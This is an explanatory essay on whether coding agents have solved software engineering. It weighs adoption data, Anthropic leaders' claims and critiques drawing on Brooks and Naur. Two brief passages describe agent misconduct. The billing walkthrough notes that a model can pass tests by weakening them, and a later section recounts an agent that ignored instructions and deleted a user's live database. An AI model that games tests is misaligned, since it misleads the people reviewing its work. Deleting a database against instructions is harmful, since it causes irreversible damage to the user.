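# Have coding agents solved software engineering? Models, harnesses and the work of engineers

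## Coding, software engineering and what a coding agent does

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model (an AI system trained to produce text and code) to change software on a person's behalf. Software engineering is the wider job of deciding what software should do, building it and keeping it working. Coding agents spread through the profession in 2025 and 2026, and now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Some of the people who build them say coding is solved. Others reply that writing code was never the hard part of software engineering, or that capable models are becoming interchangeable and the value is moving to the tools and workflow around them. These people are partly arguing about different things, as a small repair to a billing system shows.

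### One change, from request to running software

Suppose a company sells a monthly subscription with a $20 plan and a $50 plan. A customer on the $20 plan upgrades halfway through a 30-day month, gets a bill for $50 and complains. Before that complaint turns into corrected software, people have to do roughly the following:

1. Decide what they want. The $50 charge may be a mistake or a policy. Whoever runs pricing settles that customers should pay for the better plan only on the days they have it, and whether to refund the people the company has already overcharged.
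2. Specify it. A specification is a statement of what software should do, detailed enough to judge whether it does it. Here: on an upgrade, charge the difference between the two prices, times the share of the month that is left. With 15 of 30 days left, that comes to (50 − 20) × 15/30 = $15.
3. Find the place in the code. The codebase, meaning all the company's program text, may run to hundreds of thousands of lines. The fault may sit in two of them.
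4. Write the change.
5. Test it. A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the right answer, here $15. Engineers keep their old tests and rerun them after each change, to catch anything the change broke.
6. Review it. The engineer submits a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase that waits for approval. A colleague reads it, asks for corrections, and finally merges it, which means adding it to the shared code.
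7. Release it. The company puts the new version on the machines that serve customers and watches for trouble.
8. Maintain it. Six months later the company adds yearly plans. The formula still divides by 30 days, so a yearly customer who upgrades with 180 days left, at a price difference of $300, gets a bill for $1,800 instead of about $150. Somebody has to notice.

In the narrow sense, coding is writing the change. Engineers usually use the word for finding where to make the change and testing it as well, because the person who writes a fix nearly always does those too. No one uses it for deciding what customers owe. The industry calls the whole sequence the software development life cycle, which Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, describes as the path from planning through coding, testing and release.

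Developers don't use AI equally at every stage of that path. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know and 61% to find and fix faults, but only 20% use it to release, run or troubleshoot live systems. One likely reason is that results are easier to check at some stages than at others. A test can reveal a fault in seconds, but a badly chosen price may go unnoticed until customers cancel their subscriptions, if anyone notices it at all. Developers' trust in AI also depends on how easily they can check its output. In the full results, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and about 7% trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions.

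### The same change with a coding agent

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model "running in a loop with tool access" that aims to complete a given goal. A tool is an operation on a computer, such as searching files or running a command. The model takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot carry out these operations itself. The rest of the agent is called the harness, which includes the instructions, tools, context handling, checks and permissions.

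The engineer types a request: when a customer upgrades partway through a month, charge the price difference for the days left, and make sure the tests pass. The harness combines that request with a list of the available tools and any standing instructions the project keeps for agents, usually in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Projects write down their habits in these files because an agent often starts without the history that a new colleague picks up over months of review. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular projects in October 2026 and found such files in 26.3% of them, with a median length of 818 words. About half of these sets of instructions require the agent to verify its work before calling it done. Controlled studies have produced conflicting results on whether the files help.

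Then the loop begins. In each round the harness sends the model everything so far, reads the model's output for a tool request, carries the request out and adds the result to the record. For the billing bug, a run might go like this:

| Round | The model outputs | The harness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to search the code for "upgrade" | Runs the search and adds the matching lines to the record |
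| 2 | A request to open the billing file | Reads the file and adds its text |
| 3 | New text for two lines of the file | Asks the engineer for approval, if the settings require it, and saves the edit |
| 4 | A request to run the tests | Runs them and adds the report: 211 passed, 1 failed |
| 5 | A correction to an old test that expected $50, and a new test that expects $15 | Saves both |
| 6 | A request to run the tests again | Runs them and adds the report: all passed |
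| 7 | A short summary, with no further request | Ends the loop and opens a pull request |

Round 5 needs the most care. The old test expected the buggy behavior, so changing it was right. But a model can also make a failing test pass by weakening it, and a hurried reader may not notice the difference. Some projects explicitly forbid weakening tests. Zarzycki's automated labeling found such a ban in 4.9% of the instruction files that have rules about writing tests.

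The record grows with every round, and the model processes all of it again each time, which costs money. Providers measure and price model use in tokens, units of text of about three quarters of an English word. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, the twentieth input is 20,000 tokens long, but by then the model has processed 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens (providers usually discount the repeated part). The record also has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. A large codebase doesn't fit, so the agent in the example searched for the billing file instead of reading everything.

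Robbes and colleagues write that a developer can approve each of the agent's actions by hand, or set the harness to accept all of them and come back when the work is finished. Either way, the agent in this run found where to make the change, wrote it and tested it, after a person had decided what customers owe and supplied the formula.

*Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) describes a larger role for agents, in which they also draft the specification, propose designs, and sort and patch faults after release. In this arrangement, people state the intent, choose among the designs, review the code and approve its release to customers.

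Firms can change the model without changing the harness. Constantin reported that Copilot Fusion, which GitHub launched in October 2026, picks a model or a mix of models for each step of a task. This separation raises the question of whether coding models are being commoditised, meaning that rival models are becoming such close substitutes that buyers choose mainly on price. If they are, a firm can swap one model for another with little change in results, and the profit tends to go to whoever sells the part that is harder to replace.

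### From line completion to agents

GitHub Copilot, which Bhati dates to 2021, was the first AI coding tool most engineers used. It suggested the next line or block of code, and the developer accepted or rejected it. From late 2022, chat assistants such as ChatGPT wrote longer passages on request, which developers then copied into their files. In March 2024, the startup Cognition demonstrated Devin, which it presented as an "AI software engineer", and in early 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview. Robbes and colleagues found that agent use on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, grew rapidly from March 2025. Li and colleagues, whose data *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) uses, describe a shift from people writing code with an agent's help to agents writing code that people review.

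The best current measure of coding agents' use comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), a yearly count of activity on its site. More than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was 110 million pull requests, about six times the March number. The count covers pull requests, not lines of code. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) points out that the count is a minimum, because GitHub includes only the agents it can detect.

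Agents may have opened considerably more pull requests than were attributed to them. GitHub's figures imply that pull requests with no detected agent also rose, from roughly 90 million in March to perhaps 160 million in September. People may have opened that many more by hand in half a year, but it seems more likely that undetected agents account for a good part of the rise.

Amplifying (2026), a research site that tracks coding agents, sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests on 1 December and found a public sign of an agent on 17.8% of them. That is far below GitHub's figure, which is not surprising because GitHub's totals generally include private projects and developers can switch off the marks that agents leave.

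Surveys of people give much higher numbers because they count a developer who uses an agent once a week the same as one who uses nothing else. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% daily. JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 people and weighted the answers to match the world's developers, but it also sells coding agents. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) covers a wider group, including students and academic researchers, and reports that 37% used AI agents at work daily in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025.

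The figures are lower again when counted by project. Robbes and colleagues estimated that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had used a coding agent by February 2026. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) looked at popular projects that had received agent pull requests in May–July 2025 and found that the median project had only one or two in those three months. New projects adopt agents faster than old ones. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found traces of agents in 63% of Microsoft's new repositories (project folders) and 31% of its older ones, though only 52 of the repositories were new.

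None of these figures measures whether the software is any good. EconoTimes quoted Jay Parikh, the Microsoft executive who presented GitHub's new products in October, making the same point: "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters."

### Three meanings of "solved"

When people argue over whether agents have solved coding, or software engineering, they tend to mix three claims.

The most modest claim is that agents can write code to a clear specification. Given the upgrade formula and the $15 example, an agent produces a change that does what the formula requires. Researchers can check this claim directly by giving agents tasks with automated tests and counting how many the agents pass.

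A much stronger claim is that agents can deliver and maintain a change unaided. For the billing bug, an agent would have to start from the customer's complaint, establish that the $50 charge was a mistake and not a policy, raise the issue of refunds, release the fix safely, and catch the problem with yearly plans before anyone received a bill for $1,800. Even if the modest claim is true, it doesn't guarantee any of this. The fix in the example met its specification and passed every test but still went wrong later, because the specification covered only monthly plans. Testing the stronger claim requires evidence of what happens to agents' changes after they are merged.

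The claim that firms no longer need engineers is about employment, and it doesn't follow from the other two claims. If software changes become cheaper to make, a firm may want many more of them, and it will still want someone to choose among them and take responsibility for the bad ones. Alternatively, if one engineer with agents can do what four did before, a firm might cut its engineering staff but still need some engineers to supervise the agents.

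GitHub's 40% figure is decent evidence that agents write useful drafts, since developers would be unlikely to keep asking for useless ones. It is weak evidence that agents can deliver software unaided, because their drafts go through the same review as any other change before being merged. Rojas adds that reviewers often have more to read when an agent starts the pull request, since 87% of these change more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest.

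## The view that coding is solved

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and runs its team, is probably the best-known person to say that coding is solved, though he means it more narrowly than his critics tend to assume. In May 2026 the journalist Casey Newton raised the criticism that coding also takes judgment and taste, which agents often lack. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Cherny called this "totally right" and complained that people quote him out of context. He said his full claim is that "coding is solved for the kinds of coding that I do."

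Cherny works on small, fairly new codebases. Some of Anthropic's customers, such as NASA, have huge and complicated ones, and he said coding isn't solved for them yet because the model still makes mistakes. He also uses "coding" more narrowly than most engineers do. Typing code used to take about half his day, and he counts debugging, planning and talking to users as separate work.

### What Cherny reports about his own work

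In February, Munis (2026) reported in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* that Cherny had said on a podcast, "I have not edited a single line by hand since November." In January, Cherny wrote that he had submitted 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*).

Twenty-seven pull requests in a nine-hour day is one every 20 minutes. Cherny says he still checks the code, since a program with many users has to be correct and safe, and he doesn't think engineers can be "totally hands-off" yet. But at that pace he can't be reading much of each change unless the changes are small, and the number of pull requests doesn't show their size.

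His work has since moved further from the code. In June he described managing a few hundred agents in a morning, and thousands on some days. He said that another copy of Claude now writes the prompts in most Claude Code sessions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*).

### Scribes, the printing press and "builders"

Cherny's favorite comparison is with the printing press. He says about 10% of Europeans could read before it, and writing was a trade for scribes. Printing made books a hundred times cheaper, and within 50 years Europe had published more than in the previous thousand. He expects a similar change in software, because perhaps 50 million people could code in the past and now anyone who can describe a program can have one.

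He concludes that the job title "software engineer" will "start to go away" by the end of 2026 and that "builder" will replace it. As evidence, he cites his own team, where the designer, the product manager and a manager who hadn't coded in 15 years all write software with Claude. He predicts that 100 times as many people will eventually produce code as today, though he also expects the change to be "painful for a lot of people." The forecast about the title is hard to judge, because almost any firm renaming a few jobs would count as a start.

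The comparison is stronger support for his claim about who will be able to make software than for the claim that coding is solved. Scribes mostly copied texts that other people had composed, and the press took over the copying. If agents are like the press, somebody still has to work out what the program should do. Some working engineers dislike the term "builder" for roughly this reason. Drew DeVault, in LeadDev's *Claude Code creator says developers will become builders. Do they agree?* (2026), calls engineering a discipline of careful planning and understanding a system's constraints, and doesn't think a machine can be left to do it.

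### Whether engineers can matter more if coding is solved

Early in 2026, someone on X asked Cherny why Anthropic still needs engineers if Claude writes the code. He answered that "great engineers are more important than ever," because people have to prompt the agents, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build next. ITPro's *Claude Code creator Boris Cherny says software engineers are 'more important'* noted that Anthropic was then advertising 26 software engineering jobs in infrastructure.

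As a description of the present, this fits the view that coding is solved. If agents write the code, an engineer's value lies in the other work, and a good decision has more effect because agents can carry it out quickly. Anthropic's usage data are consistent with this. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well.

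It fits much less well as a forecast. Cherny's list of what engineers are for began with prompting, but within months he was saying that Claude does most of the prompting. Claude also now suggests features after scanning users' complaints, and Cherny often wakes up to finished pull requests he never asked for. He has also said that engineers still need to understand the principles underneath the code, but that "in a year or two, it's not going to matter." So by his own account, the importance of engineers seems specific to the current stage. When another user pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was forecasting full automation, Cherny replied that "Dario is talking about what's next."

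### Amodei's forecasts

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei said "we might be six to 12 months away" from models doing "most, maybe all, of what software engineers do end-to-end." This forecast is about software engineering, so it is a much bolder claim than Cherny's.

The forecast has until January 2027 to come true, and on the published evidence it hasn't yet, even at Anthropic. The closest measure is the company's estimate of who does its AI research and development. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of that work in August and was fully autonomous in none of it. "End-to-end" suggests full autonomy, which would make the relevant figure zero. Even if a person may supervise, 26% is well short of "most." The estimate is an imperfect proxy, because AI research isn't the same job as building ordinary software. Claude's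 share was also under 1% in February, so if it kept climbing at that rate, Claude could be leading most of the work by January or soon after. The forecast is further from coming true outside the AI companies. People still started more than half of September's pull requests on GitHub, as far as GitHub can detect.

Amodei has made a prediction that was too early before. In March 2025 he said that AI would write 90% of production code within six months, and many engineers doubted it, as Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) recounts. Fourteen months later, Anthropic could trace a little over 80% of the lines in its own production code to Claude, so he was roughly right about the direction of change at his own company.

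### What the laboratories' figures measure

Anthropic has published several numbers about its code, and people often quote them as if they were interchangeable. The earlier ones come from its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. The later ones come from the papers for its planned share offering, as summarized in a Chinese financial news brief, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

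| Figure | Period | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | May 2026 | Lines merged into production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude | Anthropic |
| 8 times | April–June 2026 | Code a typical engineer merges per day, compared with 2024 | Anthropic |
| Over 90% | September 2026 | Contributions to the codebase written by Claude | 金融界 |
| Over 45 times | July–September 2026 | Code contributed per engineer per day, compared with the 2024 average | 金融界 |
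| 26% | August 2026 | AI research and development work that Claude leads | Reuters |

The percentages of code written by AI are now barely informative. If Claude's share is close to 90% and the volume is 45 times the 2024 level, the remaining tenth is still about 4.5 times what an engineer contributed in 2024. Anthropic's engineers are unlikely to be typing four times as much as before. A footnote in the June essay may account for the rest, since it says that the lines not attributed to Claude include automatically generated code and that Anthropic's tracking has gaps. People probably write much less than a tenth of the code by hand.

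The volume figures need more caution. Going from 8 to 45 in a single quarter means either that output per engineer rose more than fivefold or that the two figures measure somewhat different things, so I would not treat them as one series. Anthropic itself called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines rewards quantity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median guess was that AI let them produce four times as much, and the company thought even that was somewhat high. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Globaia summarizes, puts the company's pace of model improvement at about twice its earlier rate.

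The 26% figure comes closest to measuring who does the work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology report, explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages. Claude investigated how staff had carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then graded the AI's part on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The obvious weakness of this method is that a Claude model graded Claude's own contribution.

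Insiders' round numbers tend to be higher than the measured ones. In January, Cherny said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic, while a company spokesperson told Nolan the share was 70% to 90%.

People at the other laboratories say similar things about their own work. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon wrote in January that AI wrote 100% of his code and that he was glad programming was over. A senior engineer at Google said Claude Code had re-created a year's worth of work in an hour, which is more credible because Google competes with Anthropic. The last company-wide figures that executives at large software firms gave reporters in this period were much lower. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI wrote about 30% of the company's code, and Salesforce gave a similar number, but both figures are too old to describe the end of 2026.

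### The argument, step by step

Neither Cherny nor Amodei sets the argument out as a list. Put together from their interviews and Anthropic's essay, it goes roughly like this:

1. Coding agents are improving very quickly.
2. A computer can check much of the work automatically, so an agent can keep trying until its code passes.
3. Agents can review other agents' code, so the amount that people can read no longer limits how much a team can safely produce.
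4. So coding is already solved in simple codebases, it will soon be solved in complicated ones, and the rest of software engineering will follow.

The evidence that agents do well is very good for work that can be checked automatically. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and about a 52-fold speedup by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This supports the modest sense of "solved," in which agents write code to a clear specification. In the billing example, that covers everything after somebody has written down that the customer owes $15, but not deciding that $15 is right.

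Rapid improvement supports a forecast more than it supports a claim about today. Cherny says that early versions of Claude Code ran for perhaps 30 seconds before going wrong, and that he now leaves agents running for up to 20 hours. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff give Claude, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months (again with a Claude model as the judge). About a quarter of those sessions still failed or needed a person to step in. Whether the trend carries over to NASA's codebase depends on why agents struggle there. I suspect the cause is partly weaknesses that better models would fix and partly missing knowledge that nobody ever wrote down.

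The stronger sense of "solved", in which agents deliver and maintain software unaided, depends on agents reviewing other agents' work, and this is the weakest step. Cherny says that review became the bottleneck at Anthropic when Claude took over the writing, so the company now has a group of Claude instances with different personas examine each pull request. He says they catch "pretty much every bug," though a person still gives the final approval. But in a retrospective test, Anthropic found that automated review of every change would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site. That is still useful, since good engineers had missed all of those bugs.

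Another problem with using a model to check itself is that an author and a reviewer built on the same model may well share blind spots. If the agent that fixes the billing formula leaves out yearly plans, a second copy given the same specification may not catch the omission.

None of these steps shows that firms can do without engineers, and Cherny doesn't say they can. He expects some companies to need fewer engineers and others to need many more.

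### The objection that these people sell the tools

Cherny and Amodei have an interest in people believing this. Their company, Anthropic, sells Claude Code and announced on June 1 that it had filed draft papers for a public share offering (Anthropic, 2026). It published the eightfold figure the same month. Cherny and Amodei also work in unusually good conditions, with new codebases, early access to the best models, and enough computing power to run thousands of agents overnight. Outsiders can check only part of what the company reports. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers.

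Cherny concedes the point about codebases but argues that his team is an early indicator of where everyone else is going. At a talk for startups in the Y Combinator program, he asked who had Claude Code write all of their code, and half the audience raised their hands. One person out of a couple of hundred said the model wrote none of it. By June he was saying that Anthropic's biggest customers, including NASA, were moving the same way. He also tells skeptical companies to run their own experiment by giving Claude Code to one team but not another and comparing speed, security and polish.

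Anthropic's best defense against the charge of salesmanship is that it has published figures that don't help its case, such as the zero for fully autonomous work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also says that it plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor such numbers. I think this is enough to accept the figures as honest counts, but it doesn't show that they apply to other companies. The founders who raised their hands mostly work under the same favorable conditions, running firms of a few people with brand-new code.

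Cherny's most impressive example is Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, though it too is not independent of Anthropic, which announced in December 2025 that it was buying Bun. Bun's creator used Claude to rewrite it in a different programming language in six days, which Cherny says would have taken a team of engineers about a year. Lichtenberg cautions that this developer knows the project better than anyone, so he was the best possible person to supervise the agents. A rewrite also has an unusually clear target, a nearly complete specification, because the old program already does what the new one should. Few of the changes that a company like the one with the billing bug needs will be so fully specified in advance.

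## The view that software engineering is more than coding

The agents that rewrote Bun had a working program to copy. Most software projects begin without one, and many engineers regard working out what to build as a large part of their job. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), both computer scientists at Princeton, build a general argument on this point in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, and use it to explain why they find so few layoffs that AI actually caused.

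### Deciding, executing and delivering

They describe software work as a sandwich. The top layer is deciding, which covers framing the problem, specifying the software and planning. The middle layer is executing, which covers design and writing code. The bottom layer is delivering, which covers testing, verification, integration with the rest of the system, and maintenance. The layers are kinds of work rather than stages, so engineers move back and forth between them. In the billing example, settling that a customer owes $15 is deciding, changing the two lines of code is executing, and catching the problem with yearly plans is delivering.

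Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has compressed the middle of the sandwich and left the rest "largely unchanged." They cite a study of GitHub developers in which agents increased lines of code eightfold but releases by only 30%. They also make the bolder prediction that better models alone will not automate the outer layers.

Narayanan and Kapoor say deciding is slow because it means weighing users' needs, market signals, the organization's priorities and sometimes regulation. These often conflict, and rushing the specification causes problems later. They accept that AI will take over more and more decisions. But they argue that once every firm can get a decision from AI, it no longer gives any firm an advantage, so people move on to harder decisions. They expect no limit to this progression because software keeps growing more complex.

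Delivering software is hard to automate because somebody has to answer for the result. A team that ships critical code without fully testing and understanding it endangers itself and its customers, since "today's AI is so unreliable." If models do become reliable, society can still choose to hold people accountable through norms, law and policy, a theme of the pair's longer 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect the engineer to end up like a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

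Both layers also depend on understanding the codebase, the business and its surroundings. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have not written it down, so a firm loses it when they leave.

Mistakes in delivery can do damage that far exceeds the cost of the code. *The system around the code* (Siddiqi, 2026) retells the story of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who reported in July 2025 that an agent had ignored repeated instructions and deleted his live database. The remedy was to separate the development system from the live one, so that work on the first could not affect the second. Narayanan and Kapoor think such stories go viral because they are unusual, but they also say nobody has good data on how often poorly supervised agents do high-stakes work.

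The June essay announced a sequel on why individual engineers may struggle even if overall demand stays healthy. In a July conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the wider framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity," for example if AI systems begin to improve themselves. He doesn't expect any single laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. In an interview quoted by Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he predicted that AI will do every task people can specify precisely, and that people will keep the work that has no precise specification, including working out what to do next.

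### Brooks on essential and accidental difficulty

The idea that writing code is the easier part of the job is at least 40 years old. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties belong to the problem itself. Somebody has to work out the interlocking data, rules and relationships that the program must represent. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as an awkward programming language or a slow computer.

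Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, thought four properties of software made the essential part hard to reduce. Software is complex, because its parts are nearly all different and interact. It has to conform to arbitrary outside rules. A billing system, for instance, must follow each country's tax law, and redesigning the code won't simplify the law. Software also changes constantly, and nobody can draw it the way an architect draws a floor plan.

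Brooks calculated the time a job takes by multiplying how often each task comes up by how long it takes, then adding the results. If accidental tasks take up a share *a* of the total and a new tool cuts them to zero, the remaining time is 1 − *a*, and the work goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 60 of them accidental. The tool leaves 40 hours, so the work goes 2.5 times as fast. For a tenfold gain, 90 of the 100 hours would have to be accidental, and Brooks doubted that they were, because programmers had already removed the biggest accidental tasks. He reported that high-level programming languages, which spare programmers from managing the machine's every step, had raised productivity at least fivefold. By the same formula, they had eliminated at least 80% of the earlier work.

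The formula can be applied to coding agents. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper that found developers spend 9% to 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) breaks down the paper's own data from about 6,000 Microsoft developers. On a typical day, they spent 15% of their time on code, 14% on debugging, 8% on running tests and 2% on documentation, for a total of 39%.

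| Share of time that a tool cuts to zero | Where the share comes from | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | Lowest estimate of time spent coding | 1.1 times |
| 39% | Microsoft developers: code, debugging, tests and documentation | 1.6 times |
| 50% | Boris Cherny's estimate of the time he used to spend typing code | 2 times |
| 61% | Highest estimate of time spent coding | 2.6 times |
| 90% | Brooks's threshold | 10 times |

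The limit is only as reliable as the estimate of coding's share of working time. In March, Anthropic's research staff guessed at a fourfold gain, which would require saving 75% of working time. That is more than any estimate of coding's share in the table. If the guess is even roughly right, agents are saving time on more than coding.

Brooks's division also doesn't match the sandwich exactly. He counted design as essential, along with specification and the testing of ideas, but Narayanan and Kapoor put design in the middle layer, which they say AI has already largely compressed. If they are right, AI has already taken over some of what Brooks considered essential.

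Brooks also recommended building quick prototypes to address the essential part directly. He wrote that clients don't know what they want and can't specify a modern product exactly until they have tried some versions of it. An agent can now produce a prototype in an afternoon, so by Brooks's reasoning, agents also make it easier to decide what to build.

His forecasts about AI have held up unevenly. He didn't expect AI to revolutionize software, because the hard thing is "deciding what to say, not saying it." That argument is still the core of the case against "coding is solved." But he also doubted automatic programming, in which a computer produces a program from a statement of the problem. It worked in a few well-defined areas such as sorting, and he found it hard even to imagine how it could extend to ordinary software. Coding agents now routinely write ordinary software this way, which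 is a good reason not to conclude that a machine can't do something because we can't imagine how it would.

### Naur on theory building

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) gives a different reason why code is the lesser part of the work. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, held that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do the thing in question and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

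Naur's main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a machine can run. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer, and received the full program text with notes, written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and would have wrecked its simple structure. Group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but many assorted additions had made that structure useless.

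Naur thought programmers know at least three things that documents cannot fully convey: how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, why each part is the way it is, and how best to change the program to meet a new demand. In the billing example, an engineer with the theory would know that the 30 in the formula stands for a month, and would think of it as soon as anyone mentioned yearly plans. Naur said that when the team with this knowledge breaks up, the program dies, even if it still runs. By that definition, a program that agents wrote and nobody understands is dead from the start. Naur thought a new team could not recover the theory from documents alone, and he advised it to start afresh.

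In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) makes a similar case about today's agents. He calls code a by-product of reaching clarity, and argues that people cannot delegate understanding to AI because they need to understand software to own it. He makes a few exceptions where nobody needs to read the code, including prototypes and software for personal use.

This argument counts more strongly against coding agents than Brooks's does, because a fresh agent session is worse off than group B. It has the text and some instructions but usually no member of group A to consult. The argument also casts doubt on the crane analogy. A reader commenting on Narayanan's keynote pointed out that a crane operator doesn't need to be strong, whereas someone supervising an agent that writes 10,000 lines must be able to understand them. The reader wondered how junior engineers would learn to do that if AI did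 their early work.

It is less clear that the theory can exist only in people. Naur argues that having a theory requires seeing similarities between situations, and that nobody can reduce this to rules, just as nobody can write down rules for recognizing a face. In 1985 that seemed to exclude computers. But software now recognizes faces by learning from examples, without anyone writing the rules, and language models learn in much the same way. The compiler case is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the documentation discussed at length the facilities that group B overlooked. A better reader might have found those, but not anything that group A never wrote down.

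### A request met to the letter

AI Engineer's *Software factories*, a guide to automating software production, describes a 2025 demonstration by Eno Reyes, cofounder of the startup Factory. Reyes asked the company's coding agent to retry a web scrape (an automatic copy of a page's content) whenever it came back empty. The agent returned a pull request for a person to review.

Suppose a retailer makes the same request. Every night its software collects 1,000 prices from suppliers' web pages, and 50 of the pages come back empty. The agent adds a rule that retries an empty page up to three times. It writes a test with a page that is empty the first time and full the second. The test passes, and the agent has done exactly what the retailer asked it to do.

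But 10 of the 50 pages are empty because the products no longer exist. The other 40 belong to one supplier with 200 products, whose site returns empty pages to visitors who request too many pages too quickly. The new rule adds up to 120 requests to that site, which then blocks the retailer altogether. The next morning the retailer is missing all 200 of that supplier's prices instead of 40. Whoever asked for the retries wanted a complete price list and was only guessing that retrying would produce one.

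A more capable agent might well have avoided this. Records from earlier nights would show that most of the failures came from one site, and an agent with access to those records could have asked about the site before changing anything. Deciding what to do instead is different. The software could collect prices more slowly, but then the list might not be ready when the shop opens. The supplier might sell its price data for $500 a month, which the purchasing manager would want to pay and the finance manager wouldn't. The supplier's terms might also forbid automated collection.

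| Part of the work | What a better model could do | What still needs a person or a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | Search the records and spot the pattern | Giving the agent access to the records |
| Learning what people want | Question both managers and draft a specification | Settling which manager gets their way |
| Testing the change | Predict the block and try the change on a few pages | Deciding how much risk is acceptable |
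| Releasing it | Release it gradually and undo it if prices go missing | Granting control of the live system |
| Answering for a failure | Make failures rarer | Paying for the damage and facing any legal claim |

*The End of Software Engineering* (2026) argues for a more radical change, in which agents deliver results directly rather than through software. The retailer would no longer need a program because its agent would produce a price list every morning, but the managers would still have to agree on whether to pay the supplier.

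### Whether better models would change the outer layers

Agents already do some of the work in the middle column. In the billing example the agent ran the tests, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as delivery. Many coding agents can ask the user questions and draft a plan before writing code. Claude also suggests features to Cherny's team. Paxton (2026), in *What Remains of Software Engineering*, expects AI to write more and more of the design documents that lead to code. He also recommends that agents review the code line by line, while a person reads their report and checks that the change was worth making.

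*We are all Product Engineers now* (2026) predicts that agents will take over everything that comes after writing code. It calls them mediocre at reviewing, releasing and monitoring software, but sees "nothing structural" to stop them from learning. It leaves people only the job of figuring out what other people want. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) doesn't reserve even that job for people, because theahura has heard no explanation of why AI could not do any particular thing a person does, including managing other AIs. The method theahura suggests is to pay people to let a company record them at work, then train models on the recordings.

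That method would probably teach a model a lot about interviewing users or choosing between designs, but it wouldn't give the model permission to act on its choices. Kling also quotes a passage saying that agents can't yet organize a focus group or negotiate with colleagues about a release. Both tasks depend partly on the agent's skill and partly on whether people will deal with an agent at all. Developers' low use of AI for releasing and running software doesn't show whether agents lack skill or permission, because a firm may withhold access from an agent that could do the job.

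Some of the reasons given for the claim that capability alone won't overcome the outer layers don't support it, because they describe limits on the capability of present models. One is that today's AI is unreliable. Another, which Narayanan gives in the interview for keeping unspecified work in human hands, is that nobody can be sure AI would do "a halfway reasonable job" of something new. Both are hard to reconcile with the essay's statement that capability limitations are not why the outer layers have resisted AI.

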